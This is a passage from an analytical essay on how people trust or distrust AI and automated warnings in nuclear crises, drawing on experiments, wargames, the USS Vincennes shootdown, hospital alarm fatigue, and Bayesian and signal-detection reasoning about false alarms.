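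The failure was also almost identical to the test case. Participants saw the AI give a high risk figure for a quiet crisis, learned that it was wrong, and a few minutes later saw another high figure for a crisis that looked quiet. They may have learned to recognise that particular mistake. The experiment does not show that they would have caught the opposite mistake, a reassuring assessment in a crisis full of warning signs.

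They may also have stopped listening to the AI altogether. Distrust was always the right response in the fifth crisis, so someone who weighed the evidence carefully would have given the same answer as someone who ignored the AI. But if the AI detected a real attack before the other evidence was clear, someone who ignored its warning would miss the attack. Testing for this requires another crisis in which the AI is right and the visible indicators are weak, with participants scored on both trusting the AI when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right.

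A simpler possible explanation is that the participants responded sensibly to a worse record, since an AI that has been wrong once in four times deserves less trust than one that has been right all four times. Training will help crews use a reliable system only if it keeps them alert to rare failures without convincing them that the system is poor. Researchers could test whether training can do this by showing people a failure by an older or different system, then seeing how they treat a reliable one.

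Tao's participants also had no time to become complacent again, whereas people in the flight simulator did so when the automation performed steadily. A warning crew may work with a system for years between serious errors, so the effect of one demonstration in a training course probably won't last. Instructors would need to repeat the failures at irregular intervals, vary their form, and mix them with true warnings that look implausible at first. They would also need to keep these exercises off the live system to avoid repeating the false warning of November 1979.

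### The European Leadership Network workshop

A workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, had an apparently opposite result. Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* that participants embraced AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it contradicted them.

The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups on a prototype "digital twin", a computer simulation of decision-making in a nuclear crisis, and went through the same scenario three times. In the first round, they had diplomatic options and intelligence updates, and could discuss the crisis among themselves. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added automated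 warnings at points where bias might enter the decision. The warnings did not recommend a course of action.

Afterwards, the organisers asked participants to compare their group's decisions across the three rounds. But the report contains no launch rates, escalation scores or counts of how often anyone followed the AI. Its evidence is what participants said about the exercise and about how they thought real leaders would behave. One said of the AI's output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Others said they had not known what the system was optimising for. Few groups could identify when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they might detect its errors.

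Even with counts, the design would have made it hard to isolate the effect of AI advice. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so they already knew the scenario by the third. The second round introduced several technologies at once, and none of those named gave the players advice. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, and had included the AI partly to prompt discussion of it. A discussion is not enough evidence for the summary's statement that selective trust "was shown".

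Selective trust is a plausible hypothesis, and it may be compatible with Tao's result. Pogrebna and Paul note an exception for people who are uncertain or lack confidence, who may use the system as a crutch. That fits most of Tao's participants, who had little expertise and under two minutes to decide, whereas the workshop groups had professional backgrounds and time to form a shared view. Tao's participants saw the AI's assessment alongside the indicators, so there is no record of what each of them would have concluded without it. Experimenters could test whether confident people resist advice that unconfident people follow by asking for an estimate before showing the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft.

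Selective trust would be a particular problem in missile warning, where international tension already affects analysts' judgment. If analysts also trusted the software only when its output matched their own assessment, it would be least effective at correcting their errors when those errors were most likely.

### Other games with human players

No other published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some human players to receive AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the closest match, a pair of games from 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening one of its allies, and the crisis escalated from threats to conventional strikes on early-warning radars.

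The organisers randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how extensively the rival used AI. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and military measures.

CSIS treats this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Each group had about 15 players, so the games could have missed a sizeable effect. They also tested the effect of what players knew about an opponent's AI, and no AI advised the players themselves. The report itself places the greater risk in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, which the games did not test.

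The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an exercise directly about AI in nuclear command. More than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives worked through a scenario in Washington in April 2025. The exercise was a structured discussion with no comparison group, so it can suggest how AI might affect a crisis but not how often people would follow bad advice.

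Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for games that fall between these exercises and a survey. They would be simple enough to run dozens or hundreds of times, with AI support in only some runs, but players would still face the consequences of their choices over several turns. Rautenbach thinks people behave more realistically in such games than when answering a questionnaire. That advantage is plausible for a president's deliberations, which involve other people and unfold over several steps, but less obvious for a duty officer who has to give one rating within minutes.

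In late 2021, Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt put people into a more immersive simulation, a nuclear crisis in virtual reality, for Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit*. They studied which retaliatory options participants considered valid and what information and advice mattered to them. The project was about decisions under stress in general, not about AI. But researchers could use the same setting to make the comparison missing from Tao's experiment, by giving every participant an identical assessment and telling some that it came from a machine and others that it came from an officer.

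## What deadlines and acute stress do to expert judgment

Everyone in Tao's experiment had the same 105 seconds per crisis, so the results cannot show how much the deadline contributed to the launches. Other researchers have varied the time limit. A detailed official record also describes what trained officers did with less than four minutes in 1988, when an American warship in a gun battle mistook an airliner for a fighter.

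### How people decide with less time

Someone with plenty of time can look at several pieces of evidence, think of more than one explanation and check what each would predict. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on what happens when time is short. Attention narrows, so people use less of the available information and become less vigilant. They can hold less in mind at once, which makes it harder to compare explanations or courses of action. They also start from the first figure or interpretation they meet (an anchor) and stop adjusting it sooner than they otherwise would, and they rely more on whatever pattern looks familiar.

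An officer who has to rate a missile warning at minute four is likely to anchor on the software's classification. Contrary evidence that arrives later, such as an empty radar screen, may then change the officer's mind less than it should.

Deadlines, fear and fatigue can all impair judgment, but in different ways. A deadline limits how much even a calm person can check. Fear draws attention to the threat, and can do so even when there are hours to spare. Fatigue builds up over a shift and makes it harder to keep watching. Rest would help a tired crew, but it would not give them more time to decide before a missile arrives.

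Laboratory studies of AI advice mostly test time pressure, because experimenters can easily set a deadline but cannot ethically make volunteers fear for their lives. The political scientist Rose McDermott argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that people under time pressure tend to favour feelings over facts. If she is right, a deadline would harm a frightened person's judgment more than a calm volunteer's.

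### When a first impression deserves trust

Experts often work well by relying on familiar patterns. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. In his recognition-primed decision model, a commander sees a fire as a familiar type, and so knows which signs to watch, what should happen next and what action normally works. The commander imagines carrying out that action, and changes or replaces it if something would go wrong. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, the commander reconsiders what type of fire it is.

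Klein had a much more favourable view of experts than Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment. The two worked together to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition needs a high-validity environment, where the available signs are reliably connected to what happens next. It also needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They considered firefighting and medicine fairly regular environments, and long-term political forecasting essentially unpredictable. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the judgment is right.

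Missile-warning crews meet these conditions for only part of their work. They can learn to tell whether a heat signature comes from a missile, because the physics is regular, other countries launch test missiles and space rockets often, and the crew soon finds out what each one was. But no alarm has ever turned out to be a nuclear attack, so an officer can learn to recognise a decaying rocket body but not how a real attack would differ from a fault nobody has seen before. Exercises help, although the people who write them are also guessing what an attack would look like.

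McDermott makes a similar comparison with weather forecasters, who are good at predicting rain in the short term because they do it often and soon learn whether they were right. They do worse with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rare, and nuclear crises provide far fewer cases to learn from than either.

An officer's intuition about a sensor therefore deserves more trust than their intuition about whether an enemy would attack that day. The president has had even less practice and has to judge both the warning and how to respond.

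### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made it heel sharply.

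The misidentification began with equipment that queries aircraft and displays the codes they send back. A crewman selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but he had to move the equipment's listening range by hand and left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crewman announced that the airliner was an F-14. A sailor then checked the published flight schedule but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

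Several crew members came to believe that a fighter was diving towards them, while the ship's system recorded an airliner climbing normally.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying code | A military code linked to F-14s | Only a code that any aircraft can send |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet, as one controller recalled | 11,000 feet |
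| Around the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots |

The petty officer calling out the aircraft's range and altitude said it was descending, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was watching a large display that could not show altitude in real time.

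A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive or reject data that do not fit. In Klein's terms, the crew had recognised the wrong type of situation and failed to notice the evidence that should have made them reconsider.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. The investigators also suggested that the petty officer had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or had confused the two on his screen. *The Vicennes incident* also explores the possibility that the crew mixed up the track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. They could then have correctly read the altitude of the wrong plane. Stress makes any of these mistakes more likely, but clearer displays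 might prevent a mix-up of numbers even when the crew is under stress.

Testimony about what people saw before the launch is also unreliable. One witness remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The recorded data show that it fell to that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. Some of the crew's memories of a diving fighter may have come from watching the airliner fall. But the investigators concluded that Rogers did hear reports of a descent just before he fired.

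Senior officers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Crowe noted that even at its true altitude it was low enough to attack. Rogers had already held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and his air-warfare adviser wanted to engage, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft to support the identification.

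The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. He recalled considering past flights, the lack of radar emissions, how close the aircraft would come to his ship, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. This suggests that an officer could reach the right judgment from the evidence even in a few minutes. But the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, and he gave his reasons after everyone knew it had been an airliner.

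The inquiry's findings do not fit Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had accurate altitude data but either misread it or did not check it, which is different from algorithm aversion. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

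The US military was investigating its own personnel and found no negligence. An explanation based on stress suited that conclusion. The recorded altitudes are much stronger evidence than any account of why the crew got them wrong.

### The Navy's response

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never fought a real battle. Crist suggested that the Navy consider a stress-management programme and measure how people performed when battle simulations overloaded them. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

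The Navy went on to create a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which worked on training and displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) describes one of its prototypes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues first tested experienced officers in demanding peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, and found that the existing systems did not serve the officers well. The new displays were meant to help officers recognise familiar situations and work out which explanation best fitted the evidence.

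The programme's designers wanted a display that let officers compare several explanations and see the evidence for and against each. On the Vincennes, such a display might have shown the aircraft's steady climb as evidence that it was an airliner. It could still have failed if the officers were looking only at the boats, or if the software gave too much weight to the mistaken military code. A similar display for missile warning could show an empty radar screen as evidence against an attack, but only once any missiles would have come into the radar's view.

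### AI advice with a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether people make better use of AI advice if they answer first. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of symptoms and rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering. Others gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their minds. A third group had no AI, and a fourth received a mixture of the three conditions.

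In one experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before giving their own answer responded faster and over-relied on the advice more often than people in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without time pressure. Making people answer first may therefore help most when time is short, but it also takes time. Earlier research that Swaroop and colleagues cite suggests that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice.

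An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People who had not yet worked under pressure changed their behaviour when the timer was introduced, but their behaviour stayed fairly stable when it was removed. If warning crews react similarly, a few extra minutes late in a crisis may not lead them to resume careful checking.

In both experiments, people who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so again in the second. In the mixed condition of the larger experiment, participants less prone to overreliance did better with AI than either people without AI or the AI alone. Commanders could use a test for overreliance to identify officers who need different training or a different display, but they would first need to show that results from alien-medicine puzzles predict behaviour in a warning centre.

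Experts may respond differently from puzzle-solvers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice after a two-week break. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the harm done by the time limit. But in about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led experts to replace a correct judgment with an incorrect one. This happened about as often with a time limit as without one, but the resulting errors were larger under the limit. Under time pressure, the experts also gave more weight to the AI's estimate, though still slightly less than to their own. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

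Giving advice more weight when time is short can be sensible, especially if people's own estimates have become less accurate, but it leads to larger errors when the advice is wrong. For a crew rating its confidence as none, medium or high, a similar effect might mean that wrong advice moves the rating from none to high more often, even if it doesn't change the rating more often overall.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the stable 7 percent figure. If it refers to all 560 estimates made with AI, it represents only about 39 cases, roughly 20 with a time limit and 20 without, so a moderate difference in frequency could easily go unnoticed. Also, no group repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have judged the same image differently two weeks later even without AI.

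Rosbach and colleagues cite two other experiments whose results conflict. People under time pressure relied more on automation in one by Rice and colleagues, and less in one by Rieger and Manzey. The difference may depend on how much work the advice saves. Someone who can estimate a percentage by looking at an image, as in the pathology task, has less reason to accept advice than someone who must work through a list of rules, as in the puzzles. Missile warning is more like the puzzles when the crew has to compare several sensors, and more like the pathology task when an experienced analyst can recognise a signature immediately. None of these experiments tested crews making a rare, irreversible decision while fearing for their own lives.

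### Playing the president

Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation comes closer to that situation. Participants take an oath as president, then learn of an incoming nuclear attack and have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before it destroys America's land-based missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security recruited students from the university and policy professionals in Washington for sessions between September and December 2021.

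Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles puts the figure at two-thirds and writes that many escalated even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. In December 2021, while the study was still running, Kütt told the Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond" (reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*), which suggests fewer than the one-third implied by Riles's figure. The two accounts may refer to different groups of participants, but no published paper appears to give a breakdown.

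According to a talk announcement from Stanford's CISAC, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), one experiment and two controlled observations cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and of interviews with participants as *Nuclear Biscuit*, with a release date of December 2025 and no related publication listed.

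The launch rate alone cannot show that stress caused people to launch. Some may have believed in retaliation before they put on the headset, and others may have been more willing to launch because they knew it was a simulation. The options they saw may also have affected their decisions. The Guardian's reporter had three options, and Kütt described most of the choices people made as escalatory.

Weiner's separate survey supports this concern, because more people declined to launch when the list explicitly included that choice. She told Scientific American that the people who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest casualties. Because this was a survey, people can evidently overlook an unlisted option even without the stress of a simulated attack. Weiner recommends making the choice not to launch as prominent as the others, both visually and in audio. Researchers could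 measure the effect of the deadline separately by giving everyone the same options and warning, but giving half of them an hour to decide.

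## How false alarms weaken the response to the next alarm

The participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation had no experience with the system that warned them. Officers in a real warning centre have seen their system report many possible threats, none of which was a nuclear attack. That history gives them good reason to doubt the next warning, but it may also lead them to doubt it more than they should.

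### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is true. Let *a* be the number of attacks per year (the base rate), *d* the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* the number of false alarms per year. Then

chance of a real attack, given a warning = (*a* × *d*) / (*a* × *d* + *f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that one attack occurs per century, and that a satellite system detects every attack but also produces one serious false alarm a year. Over a century, it would give one true warning and 100 false ones, so any one warning would be about 1 percent likely to be true. Better detection would not raise that figure, because the system already detects every attack. False alarms would have to become as rare as attacks for a warning to be even 50 percent likely to be true.

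Checking an independent radar makes a great difference. In the table, the radar is assumed to detect 99 percent of attacks and to wrongly confirm one satellite false alarm in 1,000 (one in 100 in the third row).

| Evidence | True warnings per century | False warnings per century | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite warning alone | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Radar confirms it | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
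| A less reliable radar confirms it | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| Radar shows nothing when it should see the missiles | 0.01 | 99.9 | 0.01% |

Even 91 percent would fall short of the 99 percent that a leader needed in the earlier example of launch on warning.

One false alarm a year is close to the historical rate. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) counted six Threat Assessment Conferences between 1978 and 1980 and averaged them over six years, which gives one a year. This estimate is rough because the data cover seven years and Hart and Goldwater attribute one of the conferences to a real Soviet training launch. Correcting for both gives about 0.7 a year.

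Marsh also estimated how often two sensor systems would raise false alarms together. If false alarms occur at random and independently, the chance of a second one within 27 minutes of the first is about one in 19,500. With that figure instead of one in 1,000, a confirmed warning would be more than 99 percent likely to be true. But both figures assume independence, and a fault in equipment the two systems share could make false confirmations far more common.

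The attack rate is a guess, since no nuclear attack on the United States has occurred in some 65 years of missile warning. Even if attacks happened once every 22 years on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 65 years. At that rate, a satellite warning alone would have only about a 4 percent chance of being true.

The base rate can change quickly, however. On a day when the chance of an attack is 1 percent, the same satellite warning would be about 78 percent likely to be true, because the chance of a false alarm that day is only one in 365. An officer who had learned in quiet years to dismiss such warnings would probably be wrong to dismiss this one. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a given day.

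### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

People may respond more weakly after many false alarms because they no longer believe the alarms, or because they no longer have the attention to deal with them. The loss of belief is called the cry-wolf effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, takes the term from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who studied how people react to a threat after an earlier warning of it proved false. Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention and response from hearing too many alarms, most of them unimportant or false. A nurse with alarm fatigue may know that alarms can be serious and still fail to notice one.

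Distrust and alarm fatigue are hard to separate in practice, because frequent false alarms can cause both. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, lists distrust as one of the causes of alarm fatigue. But the remedies differ, because people who are overloaded need fewer alarms, while people who distrust the alarms need evidence that they are accurate. One serious false alarm a year could make missile crews distrust a system without causing fatigue.

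Distrust becomes an error when people discount a warning more than the system's record justifies, or when false alarms from one sensor make them doubt another that has been reliable.

### What people do when the alarm is silent

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. If a system often gives false alarms but never misses anything, its users should check its alarms carefully and relax when it is silent.

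Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge made deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm sounded for every failure but also sounded falsely 32 times. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students what kind of error to expect.

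Students who received false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose alarm was always right. They agreed with 93 percent of true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before responding. They still accepted 35 percent of the false alarms. Students whose alarm missed failures were not slower to respond to true alarms. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures the alarm missed.

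But the false alarms also reduced reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials when no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

The students with false alarms were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their results support this for the gauge, but the two groups did not differ significantly at tracking, and each had only about eight people. The gauge also failed in half the trials, whereas missile crews have never seen the event they are watching for. The experiment is no reason to accept more misses in missile warning, where a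 miss would do far more harm than a slow response to a gauge.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital data cover far more alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, according to Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8 percent were false.

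Many other alarms are correct but require no action. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 76 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13 percent required action. On an ordinary ward, 39 percent were correct and 1 percent required action.

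In one study, nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarms when that patient's monitors had produced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, since a nurse dealing with many alarms may be busy. The study was too small to separate the two explanations.

Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) found in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond to alarms, fewer than 1 percent of which required action. But the nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses also responded faster if they had previously dealt with an alarm that needed intervention. Missile-warning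 crews have never had a true attack warning to restore their belief in alarms this way.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between the most severe and less severe alarms, using 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. At the rates the study estimated, an extra 250 alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the response to the most severe alarms and 52 seconds to the response to less severe ones.

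One nurse told the researchers that the number of alarms "leads to 'the boy who cried wolf'". This description fits the slower response to minor alarms better than the response to severe ones. Some of the delay may also have been harmless, because a minor alarm stopped by itself if the patient's readings returned to normal.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic alert when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 of these alerts and classified 45 percent as false. The rate at individual centres ranged from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's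 course before the alert sounded.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, reports the same result for 497 alerts at five facilities. The two papers should count as one finding, and a comparison of five facilities could miss a small effect.

The controllers probably did better than many nurses because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. They could check an alert in seconds by looking again, whereas a nurse outside a patient's room had to walk to the bedside or a window. Laboratory experiments support this explanation. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many unanswered, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was true. Their workload also affected how they responded.

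More of the controllers' alerts were also true. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African air traffic system over 11 months were false. It warns that controllers may disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. Wickens and colleagues' reassuring result may not hold when nearly every alert is false.

### The missile-warning conferences

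By that measure, missile warning is an even harder case. Marsh obtained yearly conference counts from NORAD that extend the figures Hart and Goldwater published.

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
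| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

By 1983 the command posts were holding about nine routine conferences a day and five a week on possible threats. Over the seven years they evaluated 999 possible threats, and none was an attack. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for when to call a conference, so it does not mean that the equipment was getting worse.

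Most of these events resembled the hospital alarms that were correct but required no action. The sensors had detected something real, or operators had changed their settings or position. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers and communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year. A crew could therefore learn that the sensors were usually right about a launch, but that a launch never meant an attack.

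Senior officers, by contrast, joined six Threat Assessment Conferences in three years and then none for the next three, although the number of possible threats kept rising. Marsh explains that NORAD's commander had become likely to stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a warning. This filtering made any warning that reached senior officers more likely to be true, but it also gave them less practice at doubting warnings.

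### Complacent or practised crews

Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought frequent false alerts had made officials careless. After the false alarm of November 1979, he complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me" (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a more favourable picture of crews who routinely went through the conference procedure for foreign launches. This routine gave them the regular practice, with quick feedback, that builds skilled intuition.

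Not everyone had become complacent. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, received a call about a false warning in October 1979 and found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. But a White House aide did not handle warnings every day, so we can't infer much from his reaction about how the duty crews felt.

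The hospital evidence suggests that crews could become slow to respond to ordinary launches but still react quickly to a display of hundreds of missiles. They would be more likely to dismiss an attack that began with something familiar, such as two missiles from a submarine, or that followed an equipment failure. In June 1980 the crews soon recognised that the data were false, but "an air of confusion" followed, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that came after false data.

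Marsh writes that if decision-makers have judged one alarm false, another "merely supports the fact that a system failure has occurred". This inference is often sensible, because the same fault may well produce more than one false alarm, as it did in June 1980. But it would lead a crew to dismiss a real attack that followed a malfunction. Crews can guard against this by checking each new warning against the sensors, whatever they concluded about the last one. After the June incidents, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews.

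The routine conferences probably did the duty crews more good than harm, because they kept them in practice with real launches, though not in recognising an attack. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether missile-warning crews respond more slowly after many false alarms. The military could test this by comparing how quickly crews recognise a simulated attack after busy weeks and after quiet ones.

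## True warnings that were not believed

No true warning of a nuclear attack is on record, so the closest evidence of how people dismiss one comes from conventional wars. In December 1941 an American lieutenant in Hawaii dismissed a radar report of the aircraft that bombed Pearl Harbor about half an hour later. In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence explained away Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war until the morning of the attack. Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of this mistake. People may be unable to tell an attack from something harmless, or they may demand too much evidence before they believe a warning.

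### Where to set the threshold

*Beyond detection rate* explains the theory in its simplest form, in which an observer receives some amount of evidence and must decide whether a signal is present. The evidence tends to be stronger when there is a signal, but noise alone sometimes produces strong evidence. The observer sets a threshold and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it.

The observer's ability to discriminate, written *d′*, is the difference between the average strength of the evidence with a signal and without one, measured in standard deviations. A second sensor or a more skilled analyst can increase *d′*, but moving the threshold cannot. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, which applies the theory to doctors' referrals for possible cancer, notes that a higher threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

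The best threshold depends on how likely an attack is and what each mistake would cost. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more probable it is during an attack than without one. Multiplying the earlier odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds. Acting is therefore the better choice when

likelihood ratio > (odds against attack) × *F* / *M*,

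where *F* is again the cost of acting on a false warning and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one.

In the earlier example, the odds were 100 to 1 against the satellite alarm being a real attack. The radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks and one in 1,000 false alarms, so its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. This changes the odds to 9.9 to 1 in favor of a real attack. With hypothetical values for the harm from each kind of mistake, those odds are more than enough to justify one decision but not enough to justify another.

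| Decision | *F* / *M* | Likelihood ratio needed | Is 990 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send bomber crews to their aircraft | 1/100 | 1 | Yes |
| Launch the silo-based missiles | 99 | 9,900 | No |

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack on the day of crisis is 1 percent. This lowers the ratio needed for a launch from 9,900 to about 27, and the same radar report exceeds it.

An officer who wants to be right as often as possible treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives this officer's threshold as the natural logarithm of the odds against a signal, divided by *d′*, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. With odds of 100 to 1 against an attack and a *d′* of 2, the officer would miss about 90 percent of attacks and still be right 99 percent of the time. A command that judged its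 officers by their accuracy would therefore reward them for disbelieving warnings.

### Teaching people to doubt

The same arithmetic applies to training against automation bias. Suppose an operator has a *d′* of 2 and a threshold midway between the two averages. An instructor who describes many machine failures might raise that threshold by one standard deviation without teaching the operator to recognise a failure.

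| | Attacks missed | False alarms believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 16% |
| Higher threshold, same discrimination | 50% | 2% |
| Higher threshold, *d′* raised to 3 | 16% | 2% |

The extra doubt may still be worthwhile if the operator was too trusting before, or if a false alarm would do far more harm than a miss. But misses will rise unless the training also helps operators tell true warnings from false ones, for instance by teaching them which faults produce which displays. Algorithm aversion can do more damage than a high threshold, because someone who ignores a reliable machine loses the evidence it provides.

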